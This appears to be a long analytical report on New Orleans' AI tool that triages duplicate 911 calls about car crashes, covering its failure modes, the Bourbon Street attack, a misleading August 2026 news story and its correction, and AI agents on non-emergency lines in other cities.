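Other centers have published similar numbers for AI on non-emergency calls. In the NTIA fact sheet, Lee Ann Magoski, the 911 director of Monterey County, California, reported that the county's system received 9,635 calls in April 2024 and resolved 2,920 of them (30.3%) without a call-taker.

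Counts do not show what would have happened without the tool, and comparing one year with another gives only weak evidence of it. Kane, operations manager of the 911 center in Arlington County, Virginia, reports in *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* that the county handled 22,167 fewer administrative calls in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022. But the county had also hired a vendor to take notices of towed cars, previously a large source of calls, so the reduction cannot all be credited to the AI system. In New Orleans, changes in staffing would make such a comparison even less reliable.

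A fairer test would be to switch the tool off on randomly chosen days over several months. The evaluator would then compare how long callers with no connection to a crash waited for a human on days with and without the tool, measured from when the call arrived. Random selection would tend to spread staff shortages, festivals and storms evenly across both groups of days. OPCD might object to turning off something it believes saves lives, but callers on the days without it would only face the ordinary queue.

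The 200-meter limit allows a less disruptive test. People who call from 190 meters away are probably much like those who call from 210, except that only the closer group can hear the automated voice. Comparing the two groups would show how the tool changes hang-ups and return calls, but not how much it shortens the queue, because both groups wait in the same queue.

Checking for wrongly diverted calls would take more work. A reviewer independent of both OPCD and Carbyne could match the phone numbers of people who hung up on the tool against later 911 calls and ambulance records, and call a random sample of those people to ask whether they had needed help. The reviewer would have to break down the results by language, since the error rate could be much higher among people who do not speak English than it is overall.

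By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 calls with no wrong diversions to show that they happen in fewer than one in 10,000 calls. At 39 calls a day, the tool would have handled that many in a little over two years. It has been running for about three years, so OPCD may already have enough recordings, depending on how long it keeps them.

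## The Bourbon Street attack and the ways the tool could fail

At about 3:15 a.m. on January 1, 2025, a man drove a pickup truck around a police car and onto Bourbon Street. He drove through New Year's crowds for about two blocks, crashed into construction equipment and began shooting, according to Axios' *New Orleans leaders face questions over preventability of terror attack*. He killed 14 people before police shot him dead.

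Fasold described the first 911 calls more than a year later, in the Times-Picayune story that Government Technology republished. He said that an AI agent answered the first two calls and then passed them to a human, and that the center's records listed the attack as a hit-and-run crash for roughly 20 seconds. His seems to be the only public account of those calls, and neither of OPCD's August 2026 statements mentions the attack.

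In the same story, Fasold said the AI would never take real emergency calls. He must have meant that it would never handle one from start to finish, because the tool has to answer a call before anyone knows what it is about.

### Why the AI answered the first two calls

Under OPCD's rules, the tool can take a call only when every call-taker is busy and a crash is already on record within 200 meters. The first call about a new event should therefore normally go to a human or wait in the queue.

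The most likely explanation is that police reported the truck by radio before any 911 caller got through. Several officers on special-event duty responded to it in the 300 block of Bourbon Street around 3:15, according to the New Orleans Police Department's *NOPD Releases Critical Incident Video from Officer-Involved Shooting During January 1 Terrorism* (2025). If one of them radioed that a truck had hit people, a dispatcher could have entered a crash in CAD within seconds. That would also explain the hit-and-run label, and 20 seconds is long enough for two nearby callers to reach the automated voice. But no published record confirms this sequence.

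An unrelated crash nearby might also have been open, which would satisfy the 200-meter rule but not explain the label. Or the tool may still have responded to spikes in calls, as the Orleans Parish Communication District first announced, although the first two calls could hardly have followed a spike. Fasold may also have meant the first two calls that reached the tool while humans were already answering others.

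The call-takers may not all have been busy. Police incident numbers run in sequence, so they give a rough idea of the workload. In the New Orleans Police Department's *Superintendent's Major Offense Log* (2025), a fatal shooting at 1:48 a.m. is number 132 of the new year and the attack, timed at 3:17, is number 205. That makes 73 incidents in 89 minutes, or one every 73 seconds. Between 7:33 a.m. and 8:28 p.m. on December 31, the police logged one every 76 seconds. The center was therefore handling police incidents at about its daytime rate when the truck struck.

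That is weak evidence, since one incident can produce many calls and the log does not show how many call-takers were working. If a call-taker was free, either the tool broke the rule or the rule did not yet apply. The Times-Picayune story describes the tool as taking any call from near a live crash, which would fit the second possibility.

### What the public records leave open

The public records do not establish how the tool came to answer calls. The state's review, the Governor's Office of Homeland Security & Emergency Preparedness' *2025 Mass Casualty Incident After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2025), lists many corrections to staff alerts and situation reports but none to 911 call-taking, and it leaves parishes to review their own response. Teneo, a consultancy hired to advise the police after the attack, focused on intelligence and street barriers, according to Axios' *Bourbon Street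 should be for pedestrians only, counterterrorism expert says* (2025).

A wrong label can last even after police know it is wrong. The offense log, which covers the night up to 7 a.m., lists the attack as "auto accident fatality" and leaves the details blank. The New Orleans Police Department's first public statement, *NOPD Responds to Fatal Traffic Crash in Eighth District Involving Multiple Victims* (2025), kept the word "crash" in its headline even though it described a driver who had opened fire on officers. Fasold's figure of 20 seconds probably refers to the incident type in CAD, which may differ from the label in the police log.

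People also underestimated the attack at first. Bill Salmeron, the chief of New Orleans EMS, told Axon (2025) that a supervisor phoned him about "a truck that hit a few people", which sounded fairly routine until he turned on his radio. The Colorado television station KRDO reported that a fire department dispatcher was soon sending crews to a "mass casualty incident". Police were already on the street, so 20 seconds under the wrong label probably made little difference to the response.

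The city's public data may not preserve the original label either. Police can change an incident's type for up to 36 hours, according to the description of the City of New Orleans' *Calls for Service 2025*. But the Orleans Parish Communication District explains on its records page that the public can request call audio, radio recordings and CAD printouts. A detailed printout could show when the incident first appeared and when its label changed, and phone logs could show whether any call-taker was free.

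The audio would be the most useful record because it would show how the two callers answered the automated voice. If they said anything but "yes", the tool returned them to a human as designed. If they said "yes", they reached a human only because they had more to tell and stayed on the line.

### A second crash inside the radius

Stephen Wood, a Northeastern University professor and former flight paramedic, thinks the biggest risk is that AI will mistake two incidents for one. In an interview for Northeastern Global News' *911 gets an AI assist* (2026), he recalled a team treating a critically injured person when a call came in about a similar injury nearby, from a different crash. Dispatchers assumed it was the same incident until someone asked why anybody would be reporting it 20 minutes later, with helicopters already circling.

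Stephen Wood said AI would not notice a clue like that, and nothing in OPCD's published rules suggests that this tool would. Callers get the same question whether they call 20 seconds or 20 minutes later, as long as the first crash is still active in CAD. But the dispatchers in his story made the mistake without any AI. The tool also leaves the decision to the caller, who can see the crash. A local driver asked about an intersection two blocks away will probably say no, but a tourist who doesn't know the streets may well say yes.

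He also gave the radius as 20 meters. It is 200 meters, which covers about 31 acres, a hundred times the area, so a second crash is much more likely to fall within it than within 20 meters.

The danger depends heavily on how many people see the second crash. Suppose each person who calls about it has a 50% chance of wrongly saying yes and hanging up. If 20 people call, the chance that all of them do is about one in a million, but if only two call, it is one in four. The real chance with 20 callers would be higher, because they all hear the same confusing question and may make the same mistake. Still, the tool is most likely to hide a crash with one or two witnesses, such as a car hitting a cyclist on a side street while the center is busy with a pile-up around the corner.

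### A crash that becomes something worse

A wrecked car can catch fire, or one driver can pull a gun on the other. Someone who calls about either is still calling about the accident, so they can truthfully say yes and probably will. The center then learns of the fire or the gun only if the caller stays on the line as requested.

That request comes just after the caller has heard that 911 knows about the accident, but the voice doesn't say which details 911 has. A woman who sees flames five minutes after the collision can't tell whether 911 knows about the fire. She and everyone else watching may reasonably assume that somebody has already reported it.

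The tool works only near car crashes, so it should stop questioning callers once staff change the incident in CAD to a shooting or an attack. OPCD has not said whether it does. If it does, the tool could have kept asking people on Bourbon Street about a crash for only about 20 seconds, by Fasold's account. If it had instead relied on a label like the one in the police log, it could have continued for hours. There is no evidence that this happened, but OPCD also did not mention in its August statements any way for staff to switch the tool off during a disaster.

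### Callers who say yes and hang up

A driver who saw a child in the back seat might say yes and hang up because she thinks 911 already knows about the child. A detective could trace her through the call logs the next day, but that would be too late to help a trapped child.

Without the tool, the same driver would have waited in the queue. If she had given up, the center would normally have called her back, and a call-taker might have learned about the child. With the tool, she gets no callback, but other callers reach a human sooner. This is probably a good trade if almost every driver who hangs up has nothing to add, but OPCD has published no follow-up of those drivers that would confirm it.

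Asking one more question, such as whether anyone is trapped, could catch some of these cases. It would take callers a few seconds and wouldn't use a call-taker's time. But the software could misinterpret the answer, and the question would send more people back to the queue, so OPCD would have to test whether it helped.

A caller might also say "Yes, and one of them has a gun." Taken literally, OPCD's rule would send this caller to a human, because the answer is more than a "yes". Software that only checks for the word "yes" would treat the call as a duplicate, and a caller told that 911 is aware of the accident may think it is also aware of the gun. OPCD has not explained which way its tool works.

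Callers are more likely to answer in full sentences if they think they are talking to a person. OPCD does not explicitly tell callers they are speaking to an AI system, according to Government Technology, although the voice is obviously not human. A short notice at the start of the call would encourage one-word answers.

### Silent, whispering and injured callers

The rules give fairly good protection to a caller who can't speak. Silence doesn't count as a "yes", and neither does a groan or a whisper that the software can't make out. The call goes to a human or back to the queue, so the automated question should delay this caller by only a few seconds.

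Someone hiding from an attacker might whisper "yes" to anything to keep the line open. She would still reach a call-taker, because the tool can't end the call. The same is true of an injured driver who says yes and then loses consciousness with the phone connected.

If his battery dies instead, his call looks the same as one from a passerby who said yes and hung up, so he may get no return call. OPCD's statements also do not cover a frightened person who hears a machine and hangs up before answering. Calling back everyone who did not clearly say yes would protect that person, but not the driver whose battery died.

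### Wrong locations

An error in a phone's location does little harm by itself. If the system wrongly places a caller inside the radius, she hears a question about a crash she may not have seen, says no, and returns to the queue. If it wrongly places a witness outside the radius, he waits for a human, as he would have without the tool. The error becomes dangerous when it places someone reporting a new crash inside the radius of an old one, because a careless "yes" could hide the new crash.

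A wrong location for the crash itself is more serious. If the first caller names the wrong intersection, later callers usually give the center a chance to correct it, because call-takers begin by asking where the emergency is. The tool instead names the location and asks the caller to confirm it. A driver who thinks the named corner is close enough will say yes, and the ambulance may go to the wrong place.

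The Bourbon Street attack shows how hard it can be to give an event a single location. The fire dispatcher sent crews to Canal and Bourbon, police logged the attack at Bourbon and Iberville, and officers confronted the truck in the 300 block of Bourbon. All three places were on or near the truck's path. A person standing beside the wrecked truck might have answered either yes or no if asked about "the accident" at Canal Street.

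OPCD could reduce this risk with information it already has. If five people say yes and their phones are all 150 meters north of the recorded crash, a call-taker should probably check the address.

### Accents, languages and misheard answers

If the speech recognition software mistakes "yes" for another answer, a driver with nothing to add waits for a human. Mistaking another answer for "yes" is much worse, because a person who may need an ambulance then hears that they can hang up. That person stays connected unless they hang up.

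OPCD and Carbyne have published no error rates for the tool's speech recognition, whether for local accents, distressed callers or noisy streets. The usual measure, word error rate, is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. It would not be enough here, because a system could garble a fifth of a panicked caller's words and still reliably tell "yes" from "no". The useful figures would be how often the tool detects a "yes" that nobody said and how often it misses a real one.

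An example with invented rates shows why the two kinds of error need separate figures. Suppose the tool speaks to 40 people a day and four of them answer something other than yes. If it mistakes one in 200 of those answers for a yes, it will wrongly tell about seven people a year that they can hang up. If it also misses a tenth of the 36 genuine yeses, three or four more drivers a day will wait for a call-taker. At Carbyne's implied 2 minutes 40 seconds a call, those calls would take about 10 minutes of staff time a day. The software should therefore accept a "yes" only when its confidence score is very high, even if it then misses many real ones.

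OPCD's training on local 911 recordings should help with New Orleans accents and street names, but it may help less with languages the center seldom hears. In 2022, close to 5,400 of OPCD's 1.2 million calls came from people who did not speak English, Fasold said in a statement from the Orleans Parish Communication District (2023). At that rate, only about 16 of the 3,500 calls Carbyne counted in 90 days would have come from such callers. If OPCD's error-free review covered a similar number, the true error rate for this group could still have been as high as 17%.

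The 1.2 million probably includes calls to other lines, since OPCD's 911 lines received about 1,230 calls a day in the spring of 2024, a rate of some 450,000 a year. If all 5,400 were 911 calls, the review would have covered about 42 of them, and the upper limit would be 7%. Either way, the review provides little evidence about how the tool handles calls from people who don't speak English.

These callers may also misunderstand the question. OPCD supports multiple languages but has not explained how the tool chooses which one to speak. A tourist who hears the question in English might say "yes" because it is the English word he knows. He wouldn't understand the invitation to hang up either, so he would probably stay on the line, and he would be safe if he did.

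### Objections to an AI that handles whole calls

Much of the public criticism concerns a system that New Orleans does not have. Some people in danger from a partner call 911 and pretend to order a pizza, hoping the call-taker will understand. A commenter quoted in TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) wondered what would happen if AI answered such a call. Stephen Wood feared the AI might take the order literally and suggest the nearest pizzeria.

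The New Orleans tool can't do that. Even if a woman reached the automated voice and asked for a pizza, her order wouldn't count as a "yes", so she would go back to the queue and a human would have to recognize the code, as before.

The same reply applies to several of Stephen Wood's other examples. He doubted that AI would recognize "got the sugar" as meaning diabetes, and worried that it would miss the meaning behind a suicidal caller's words. Those are good reasons not to let AI conduct an emergency interview, but this tool only has to detect that the caller has not said yes.

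Some TechSpot commenters compared the tool with McDonald's automated drive-through ordering. McDonald's ended a test of that system at more than 100 restaurants in 2024, after customers shared examples of wrong orders. A drive-through system has to understand an open-ended request, which is much harder than recognizing one word. According to Salinas, a commenter who said he had been a dispatcher for 11 years called the New Orleans plan "the worst idea you could possibly think of". He pointed to calls that are difficult even for experienced humans, but most of those would still go to a human.

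Fasold sets a similar limit. "If an AI was handling something and it messed up, someone could die," he told Axios, adding that OPCD would never take that chance on 911. His promise is too strong if it covers the triage tool, since a wrongly diverted caller could also die, and it makes more sense as a promise not to let AI handle an entire emergency call. Nick Mattei, a computer scientist at Tulane University, was more careful, telling the Times-Picayune that AI can free up government resources in "very well-contained applications".

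Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, a law fellow at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit research group, told Northeastern Global News that agencies should guard against "mission creep", including a gradual move to AI that handles 911 calls entirely. The concern is reasonable, because OPCD has already explored other clusters of calls, though only in tests. A version for fires or shootings would probably have to ask callers what they can see and interpret their answers, so the objections about coded language and dialect would apply to New Orleans too.

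## The August 2026 news report and its correction

Public alarm about AI taking over 911 calls in New Orleans came largely from one story in the Shreveport Times, a newspaper at the other end of Louisiana. The reporter, Presley Bo Tyler, covers the state for the USA Today Network. The story is dated July 28, 2026, but OPCD seems not to have noticed it until August 7.

### From the headline to the apology

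At 11:03 a.m. New Orleans time on Thursday, August 6, the Wayback Machine, an online archive of web pages, saved a copy of Tyler's story. The headline was "New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls instead of a human."

According to an explainer that the Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD) published on Saturday, its staff found the story early on Friday and began trying to reach the reporter and her editors. Fasold issued a statement on Friday calling the story "highly inaccurate". By then the claim had reached Texas, where a morning radio show on Houston's 94.5 The Buzz (2026) posted *New Orleans Will Use AI to Answer 911 Calls Instead of Humans*. Scott (2026) was more careful, writing in *New Orleans Using AI to Answer 911 Calls* on a Lafayette radio station's website that AI may answer "in some situations".

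Over the weekend the technology forum Slashdot reposted the story under its original headline, while TechSpot explained that the headline had misled people. Axios reports that the New York Post, Fox and Newsweek ran similar versions, but does not give their dates.

On the morning of Monday, August 10, senior editors at USA Today, the paper's parent company, agreed to change the story, according to OPCD's *Shreveport Times apologizes for incorrect story on AI & New Orleans 911* (2026). The new version went up at 1:04 p.m. under the headline "New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies." At the top, the paper said only that it had updated the story "to include more information".

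The paper apologized on August 11, by email and in an editor's note above the story. The editors conceded that the original "did not meet our editorial standards" and promised a "thorough review", but did not identify any errors. Fasold thanked them for the apology, "however belated it may be".

Axios published its account of the episode on August 13. The latest coverage seems to be Knutsson's August 25 column for Fox News, which accurately described the tool's narrow use and did not mention the dispute. The Shreveport Times does not appear to have published the results of its review by early December 2026.

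### July 28 or August 6

Sources give different dates for the story. Northeastern Global News gives July 29, and TechSpot gives Thursday, August 6. In his statement for the Orleans Parish Communication District, Fasold wrote that the paper posted it "late on August 6", but the Wayback Machine already had a copy that morning.

July 28 is the best-supported date. It appears at the top of both versions and in the story's web address. The archived page also links to other stories on the paper's site from July 13, 22 and 27, but to none from August.

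A headline change may also explain why a nine-day-old story suddenly spread. The story's web address is worded as a question about whether New Orleans is using AI to answer 911 calls "instead of human dispatchers". Newspapers often build the address from the first headline, so the original headline may have been a question that the editors replaced with a flat statement around August 6. Neither the paper nor OPCD has confirmed this.

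### The two versions compared

The original headline is nearly true of a few calls, since an automated voice does answer them first. But "will" made a tool in use since 2023 sound new, and without "some", readers could easily think AI would answer every call.

Tyler's text was more accurate than the headline. She wrote that the AI asks callers whether they are reporting a known incident, that anyone who says no goes to a human, and that OPCD would not use the AI to handle emergency calls. She did not write that any call-taker would lose a job. But she also warned of the risks of relying on a bot to handle "all emergency calls", which nobody had proposed.

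| Point | Original | Revision of August 10 | Better-supported account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the tool | OPCD is "currently testing" it | In use for two years | In use since fall 2023 |
| Calls covered | Surges of calls about one incident, with crashes as an example | "Mainly" calls about car crashes | Only calls about car crashes |
| Distance from the crash | Not given | 200 meters | 200 meters |
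| Call-takers all busy | Not mentioned | Required | Required |
| Caller with another emergency | Goes to a human | Returns to the queue for a human | Returns to the queue for a human |
| Caller who says yes | Can receive "information or updates" | The same phrase, plus OPCD's rule | Hears that 911 knows about the crash, and may hang up or stay on the line |
| AI on the 311 line | In use since April | Not mentioned | Still in development in August |

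Tyler could have avoided several of these errors by following an article she linked to, the Times-Picayune story republished by Government Technology. It reported that AI agents had been triaging 911 calls since 2023, gave the 200-meter radius, and reported that AI was still months from starting on the 311 line. Government Technology's summary of the story also uses the words "instead of a human", but to describe 311 calls. Whoever wrote the Shreveport headline may have applied them to 911 by mistake.

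The Times-Picayune story left out the requirement that all call-takers be busy, so a reporter who had not heard Fasold's radio interview would have needed to ask OPCD.

### Were OPCD's complaints fair?

In its demands to the paper, OPCD said the story was poorly researched, contained major errors, had an inflammatory headline, and was published without any attempt to contact the agency. The differences between Tyler's text and the article she cited support the first two complaints, and the headline was misleading. Only OPCD has said that the paper made no attempt to contact it, but the paper does not seem to have disputed this.

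OPCD overstated its case when it wrote in its explainer that the story contained "no sourcing for the allegations". Tyler credited Government Technology for the figures on 311 calls and Police1, a news site for police officers, for a warning about bias in policing software, and she linked to both. A fairer objection would have been that she gave no source for her statement that OPCD was still testing the tool, and that the article she cited contradicted it.

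The agency also complained of several days of "radio silence" from the newspaper. OPCD started calling on a Friday and heard back on Monday morning. Most of that delay fell on a weekend, but it was still a long time to leave a misleading headline about an emergency number online.

OPCD called the original headline "baseless" clickbait. The headline was misleading but had some basis, because people who call 911 in New Orleans can reach an AI. OPCD also added to the confusion over when the tool came into use, because the revised story and TechSpot both repeated the two-year figure from Fasold's statement.

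### What the revision still gets wrong

The revised story credits the explanation of the tool to an "Orleans Parish Police Department", which does not exist. The city's police force is the New Orleans Police Department, and OPCD is a separate agency. The story also attributes a quotation from Fasold's statement to "the department", so readers could conclude that the police run the 911 center.

Tyler now writes that the AI filters "non-important calls" from emergency calls, but the software cannot judge importance. She also kept a passage about training AI to predict patterns such as rush-hour surges, which the New Orleans tool does not need to do. She kept the warning about relying on a bot for all emergency calls too, although she writes in the new second paragraph that the tool handles "some, not all" of them.

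The revision names fewer sources than the original. It drops the references to Government Technology and Police1, as well as a passage on biased policing software that had little to do with crash calls. The new material comes almost entirely from OPCD, including its judgment that the tool "has been a success". The revision describes the tool more accurately, but it gives no performance figures and quotes no outside expert, so readers cannot assess that judgment.

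### Errors that other outlets added

Some later stories were less accurate than the original. Salinas misdated the tool's launch to late July in the Daily Wire and wrote that OPCD "first tested it" on the 311 line. The 311 agent was actually a separate project that had not started taking calls. Tyler's original story probably led to this mistake, because it described AI as working on 311 since April and "now" answering 911.

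Salinas also changed the rule for when the tool answers. She wrote that OPCD mainly uses it in "two situations", when a caller is near a known crash and when every call-taker is busy. Both conditions must be true at the same time. If either were enough, anyone calling during a busy period could reach the AI, even if they were far from a crash.

Another passage says New Orleans officials believe the system can work with human oversight, careful training and strong cybersecurity. In the original story, Tyler made that assessment without attributing it to anyone. Salinas had probably seen OPCD's response, since she reported Fasold's denial that AI would replace people, but her headline still said the city was handing over its 911 calls.

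Coverage abroad also changed the story. ARY News' *New Orleans uses AI to help manage 911 emergency calls* (2026), published in Pakistan on August 9, began by reporting that "the US is set to introduce" the technology. The article described OPCD as still evaluating the tool and at one point called the agency "OKCPD".

The Christian Broadcasting Network posted *Major US City Becomes First in Country to Hand 911 Calls Over* (CBN News, 2026) three minutes before the corrected version appeared in Shreveport. The word "first" has some support, since Fasold told Axios that OPCD was the first American emergency center to use AI for 911 calls. The Times-Picayune had more cautiously described it as "among the first". But "becomes" was wrong because the city had started in 2023, and it had handed over only a small share of its calls.

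A different mistake appears in a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. *New Orleans Used AI to Answer 911 Calls Without Public Disclosure* (2026), an AI-generated entry dated August 6, correctly gives three years of use and describes the calls as mainly duplicate reports of crashes. But its title is wrong if "public disclosure" means telling the public that the tool exists, because OPCD announced it in June 2023 in *Orleans Parish Communication District to be the First*. The entry's narrower claim that OPCD did not inform callers is better supported. The database classifies the case as a hazard, meaning that it could plausibly cause harm, and reports no actual harm.

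Other outlets got the main point right by using different sources. News Talk 96.5 KPEL, a Louisiana radio station, relied on a report by the New Orleans television station Fox 8 and on Fasold's comments. KPEL reported in an undated article that the AI does not answer every 911 call and that callers who need help go to a person.

### How people reacted

Axios reported that worried residents called City Council members and the office of Mayor Helena Moreno, who then contacted Fasold's team. Fasold did not say how many people had called. He responded that "we're not looking to replace people with computers" and that the tool was still used only for crash calls.

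Slashdot's repost of Tyler's story drew 74 comments. The repost included her explanation that callers who say no go to a human, but many commenters still wrote about an AI that would handle entire emergencies. One asked whether callers would have to "wait out the list of incidents" before reporting a stroke. The original story left out the 200-meter rule, which would have largely addressed that concern.

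Another commenter asked who would take responsibility if someone died because of the AI. A reader replied by asking who takes responsibility when someone dies because duplicate calls have tied up the lines. A third person, who had once called 911 in New Orleans, thought AI would probably be an improvement.

The American Civil Liberties Union of Louisiana was less concerned. Its communications director, Jesse Vad, told Northeastern Global News that the organization was not currently following AI on 911 and was watching the use of police drones instead.

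Earlier reports of the tool had caused much less reaction. StateScoop reported in 2024 that New Orleans was triaging emergency calls with AI, and the Times-Picayune described the tool again in the spring of 2026. The August story probably caused a stronger reaction largely because of the phrase "instead of a human," although national coverage also brought it many more readers. In the Government Technology article, Mattei, the Tulane computer scientist, had suggested another reason for unease. He said people accept AI in devices they buy for their homes but may be squeamish when their government chooses it for them.

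OPCD said the story had done "serious harm to the public trust". Some residents were worried enough to call elected officials, but OPCD has published no evidence on whether the story changed how people use 911. The greatest danger would be that someone with an emergency hears the automated voice, assumes no human is available, and hangs up. OPCD could check for this by comparing how many callers hung up before answering the tool's question in the weeks before and after August 6.

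## AI on non-emergency lines in New Orleans and other cities

While OPCD was defending its narrow use of AI on 911, it was also preparing a voice agent for 311. The crash-call tool on 911 asks a set question and listens for one word, whereas the voice agent holds a spoken conversation. It was trained on three years of 311 calls, according to the Times-Picayune story that Government Technology republished. Fasold described its manner as "customer service-centric, polite", and it can pronounce the street name Tchoupitoulas.

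The agent can give information, but it can't open a service request, the ticket used to send a crew to a pothole or a broken streetlight. Fasold estimates that half of all 311 calls are only requests for information, so the agent could complete at most about half of the calls.

Other software in New Orleans already takes written service requests. Jazz, a chatbot the city launched in 2021, accepts them by text message and on the web, according to Verite News' *Cantrell partnered with tech guru to launch AI-powered 311 chatbot* (2025). ChatNOLA, an AI chatbot that entrepreneur Matt Wisdom launched in February 2025 without a city contract, does too. OPCD may still have good reason to be more careful with phone requests, because vague or duplicate requests slow down repairs. Matthew Young, who has studied 311 systems, told Verite News that San Francisco had this problem after it began taking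 requests through Twitter in 2009. City workers had to clarify many of them and log them again.

Even with this limit, the 311 agent could spare OPCD staff more calls than the crash-call tool does. When the city merged 311 into the 911 center in 2019, 311 received at least 15,000 calls a month. If the volume is similar today and the agent completes half of them, staff would take about 250 fewer calls a day, more than six times the 39 daily "events" that Carbyne counted for the crash-call tool. But many of those 311 calls would come at quiet times, while the crash-call tool works when every call-taker is busy.

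### Whether the 311 agent has started

Tyler's original Shreveport Times story dated the AI agent's start to April 2026, but the Government Technology article she cited said it was still months away. That article's headline may have misled her, since it calls New Orleans the "latest to answer nonemergency calls with AI", as if the agent had already started.

On August 13, Axios reported that OPCD was still working on the agent, so it had probably not started regular service by then. No later report seems to record a launch, but OPCD told the Times-Picayune it did not plan to announce when the agent went live, so it may already be answering calls. A resident could check by calling 311 with a question about garbage collection, since the agent's voice is obviously not human.

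### When a 311 call is an emergency

Fasold is willing to accept more risk on 311 than on 911. An AI error on the non-emergency side is "not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience," he told Axios, whereas an error on 911 could kill someone.

People sometimes call a non-emergency number during an emergency, so an AI's mistake there can be more serious than giving a caller the wrong day for garbage pickup. In Volusia County, Florida, someone called the sheriff's non-emergency line about a minor car accident and mentioned chest pains. The county's AI agent, Ava, detected the remark and transferred the call to 911, according to Police1's *Fla. sheriff's office cuts down dispatcher OT by automating non-emergency calls*. If the software had missed the remark, it might have continued to handle the call as a routine accident report.

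A line for potholes and streetlights probably gets fewer emergency calls than a sheriff's line for noise complaints and minor crashes, but it will get some. For example, someone reporting a flooded underpass might mention a car in the water. Wrong information can also do harm. A caller asking whether their tap water is safe needs current information, which three years of past calls can't provide.

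The 311 agent has a harder job in one respect than the crash-call tool, which only has to detect a "yes". The agent keeps callers on the line until it finds a reason to transfer them, so it has to recognize an emergency in whatever words they use, including the slang and coded language that worried Stephen Wood.

Small error rates add up on a busy line. In Canada, Peel Regional Police's *Peel Police Introduce AI Tool to Improve Non-Emergency Call Handling* reports that a line now using a voice agent receives about 300,000 calls a year. If one call in 500 were an emergency and the agent missed one emergency in 20, it would miss 30 emergencies a year. Both rates are invented for illustration.

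Fasold's argument therefore holds only if the 311 agent quickly passes nearly every emergency to a human. OPCD has not published a rule for when the agent would transfer a call.

### How agents decide to transfer a call

Frisco, Texas, has one of the clearest public rules for when AI must transfer a call to a person. The police department's agent does so immediately if it detects an emergency, can't understand the caller, encounters a language it doesn't support, or meets a situation outside its procedures, according to Dallas Express' *Meet Hyper*. Callers can also ask for a human at any time. Only the first trigger requires the software to recognize danger, so the others could catch some emergencies that it misses, such as a call from a stroke patient whose slurred speech it can't understand.

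In Colorado Springs, Colorado, police bought their agent from Axon, which now also owns Carbyne. They call it Sarah and first tested it on April 29, 2026, according to KRDO's *CSPD tests AI agent on non-emergency calls*. Deputy Chief John Koch said the agent sends a call straight to a 911 call-taker if it "anticipates or hears" an "emergency situation", a disturbance, a fight or violence, according to KOAA's *The Colorado Springs Police Department is testing an AI agent*. Most of these are police matters, so chest pain would have to count as an "emergency situation", the vaguest item on the list. KOAA also reported that callers may not realize they are talking to AI, which would make them less likely to ask for a person.

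Fort Worth, Texas, also uses human monitors. People who call a ten-digit city number to report fireworks or an abandoned vehicle reach a virtual assistant that speaks English and Spanish. Emergency call staff monitor every conversation in real time, according to the City of Fort Worth's *City Times* (2026). They could step in if the software missed an emergency, although the newsletter doesn't explain what causes the software to transfer a call.

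Having employees follow the agent's calls uses up some of the time it saves. If each employee can follow only one conversation, the city could have that employee answer the phone instead. Police1 reports that Volusia County needs only one supervisor to oversee its AI-handled calls. This frees more staff but leaves less attention for each caller. Fort Worth and Volusia County may use the same software, since both agents are called Ava. Volusia's comes from Aurelian AI, a Seattle company, according to the Volusia Sheriff's Office's *VSO deploying A.I. assistant for non-emergency calls* (2025).

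Some agencies give the software a narrower job. ABC15's *Phoenix 911 dispatchers now use AI to handle non-emergency calls* describes a system that uses yes-or-no prompts to work out whether a caller needs a human. This is similar to the crash-call question in New Orleans, but the Phoenix system speaks 36 languages, according to the Phoenix Police Department's *AI-Powered Call Triage Coming to Phoenix PD Non-Emergency Line* (2025). The San Diego County Sheriff's Office launched an agent in March 2026 that sorts calls and transfers callers to a dispatcher or an outside agency, according to Figueroa's *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI* (2026).

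### How many calls the agents complete

In three live trials, Fort Worth's AI agent handled roughly 26% of 12,000 non-emergency calls, or about 3,100. The figure comes from Citizen Portal's *Fort Worth 911 says answer‑time standards met after consolidation and tech pilots* (2026), an AI-written summary of a city committee meeting. "Handled" probably means no human had to take the call, but the summary doesn't define the term. The trials were small for a center that processes more than 1.2 million calls a year, according to the City of Fort Worth's *Emergency Communications* page.

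At the same meeting, Aubrey Insco, who presented the figures, said Fort Worth was meeting the standard of answering 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds. Insco credited a staffing change made the previous spring. The City of Fort Worth did not announce its agent until December 10, 2025, so the agent is unlikely to explain the improvement.

Agents elsewhere have reported both similar and much higher shares.

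| Agent | Share completed without a transfer to staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Worth | About 26%, if "handled" means completed | 12,000 calls in three trials, reported in March 2026 |
| Monterey County, California | 30.3% | 9,635 calls in April 2024 |
| AI Annie | 62% | Calls to one center's non-emergency line after an early-September rollout |
| Colorado Springs | No published figure found | Launch announced September 22, 2026 |

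The figure for AI Annie comes from Local News 8, an Idaho television station. The station says the agent handles these calls "entirely," but also reports that emergency communications officers review every one for accuracy before sending it to responders, so the calls still take some staff time.

The differences may depend more on the kinds of calls than on the software. In Fairfax County, Virginia, more than 30% of non-emergency calls in 2024 were simple questions (Fairfax County, 2025). An agent that could only answer questions would complete about a third of the calls there and half of the 311 calls in New Orleans. An agent that also takes reports, as AI Annie seems to, can complete more. A high completion rate isn't necessarily a good sign, because an agent that refused to transfer anyone would complete 100% of its calls.

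Colorado Springs launched its agent after nearly five months of testing (Smith, 2026, *CSPD launches AI agent on non-emergency calls*). The police said the system was designed to "enhance emergency and non-emergency call response" (Sirkin, 2026, *Colorado Springs Police Department launches AI system*). They probably meant that call-takers with fewer routine calls can answer 911 sooner, but readers could take the phrase to mean that AI now answers 911 calls, the misunderstanding that caused trouble in New Orleans. In April, Koch had told KRDO that using AI to answer 911 calls was "not even an idea for us".

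### What has gone wrong

Agencies publicize the calls their AI agents handle well, but none of the agencies described here appears to have published a count of missed emergencies. Such errors are easy to overlook. If the Volusia caller with chest pains had given up on Ava and dialed 911 himself, his first call might have looked like an ordinary hang-up.

AI Annie has a "success rate" of 94%, according to Local News 8. If the other calls are failures, the agent fails on about one call in 17, but a failure could be anything from a misspelled street to an undetected heart attack. Officers who review the calls afterward can correct a misspelling, but they may be too late to help someone having a heart attack.

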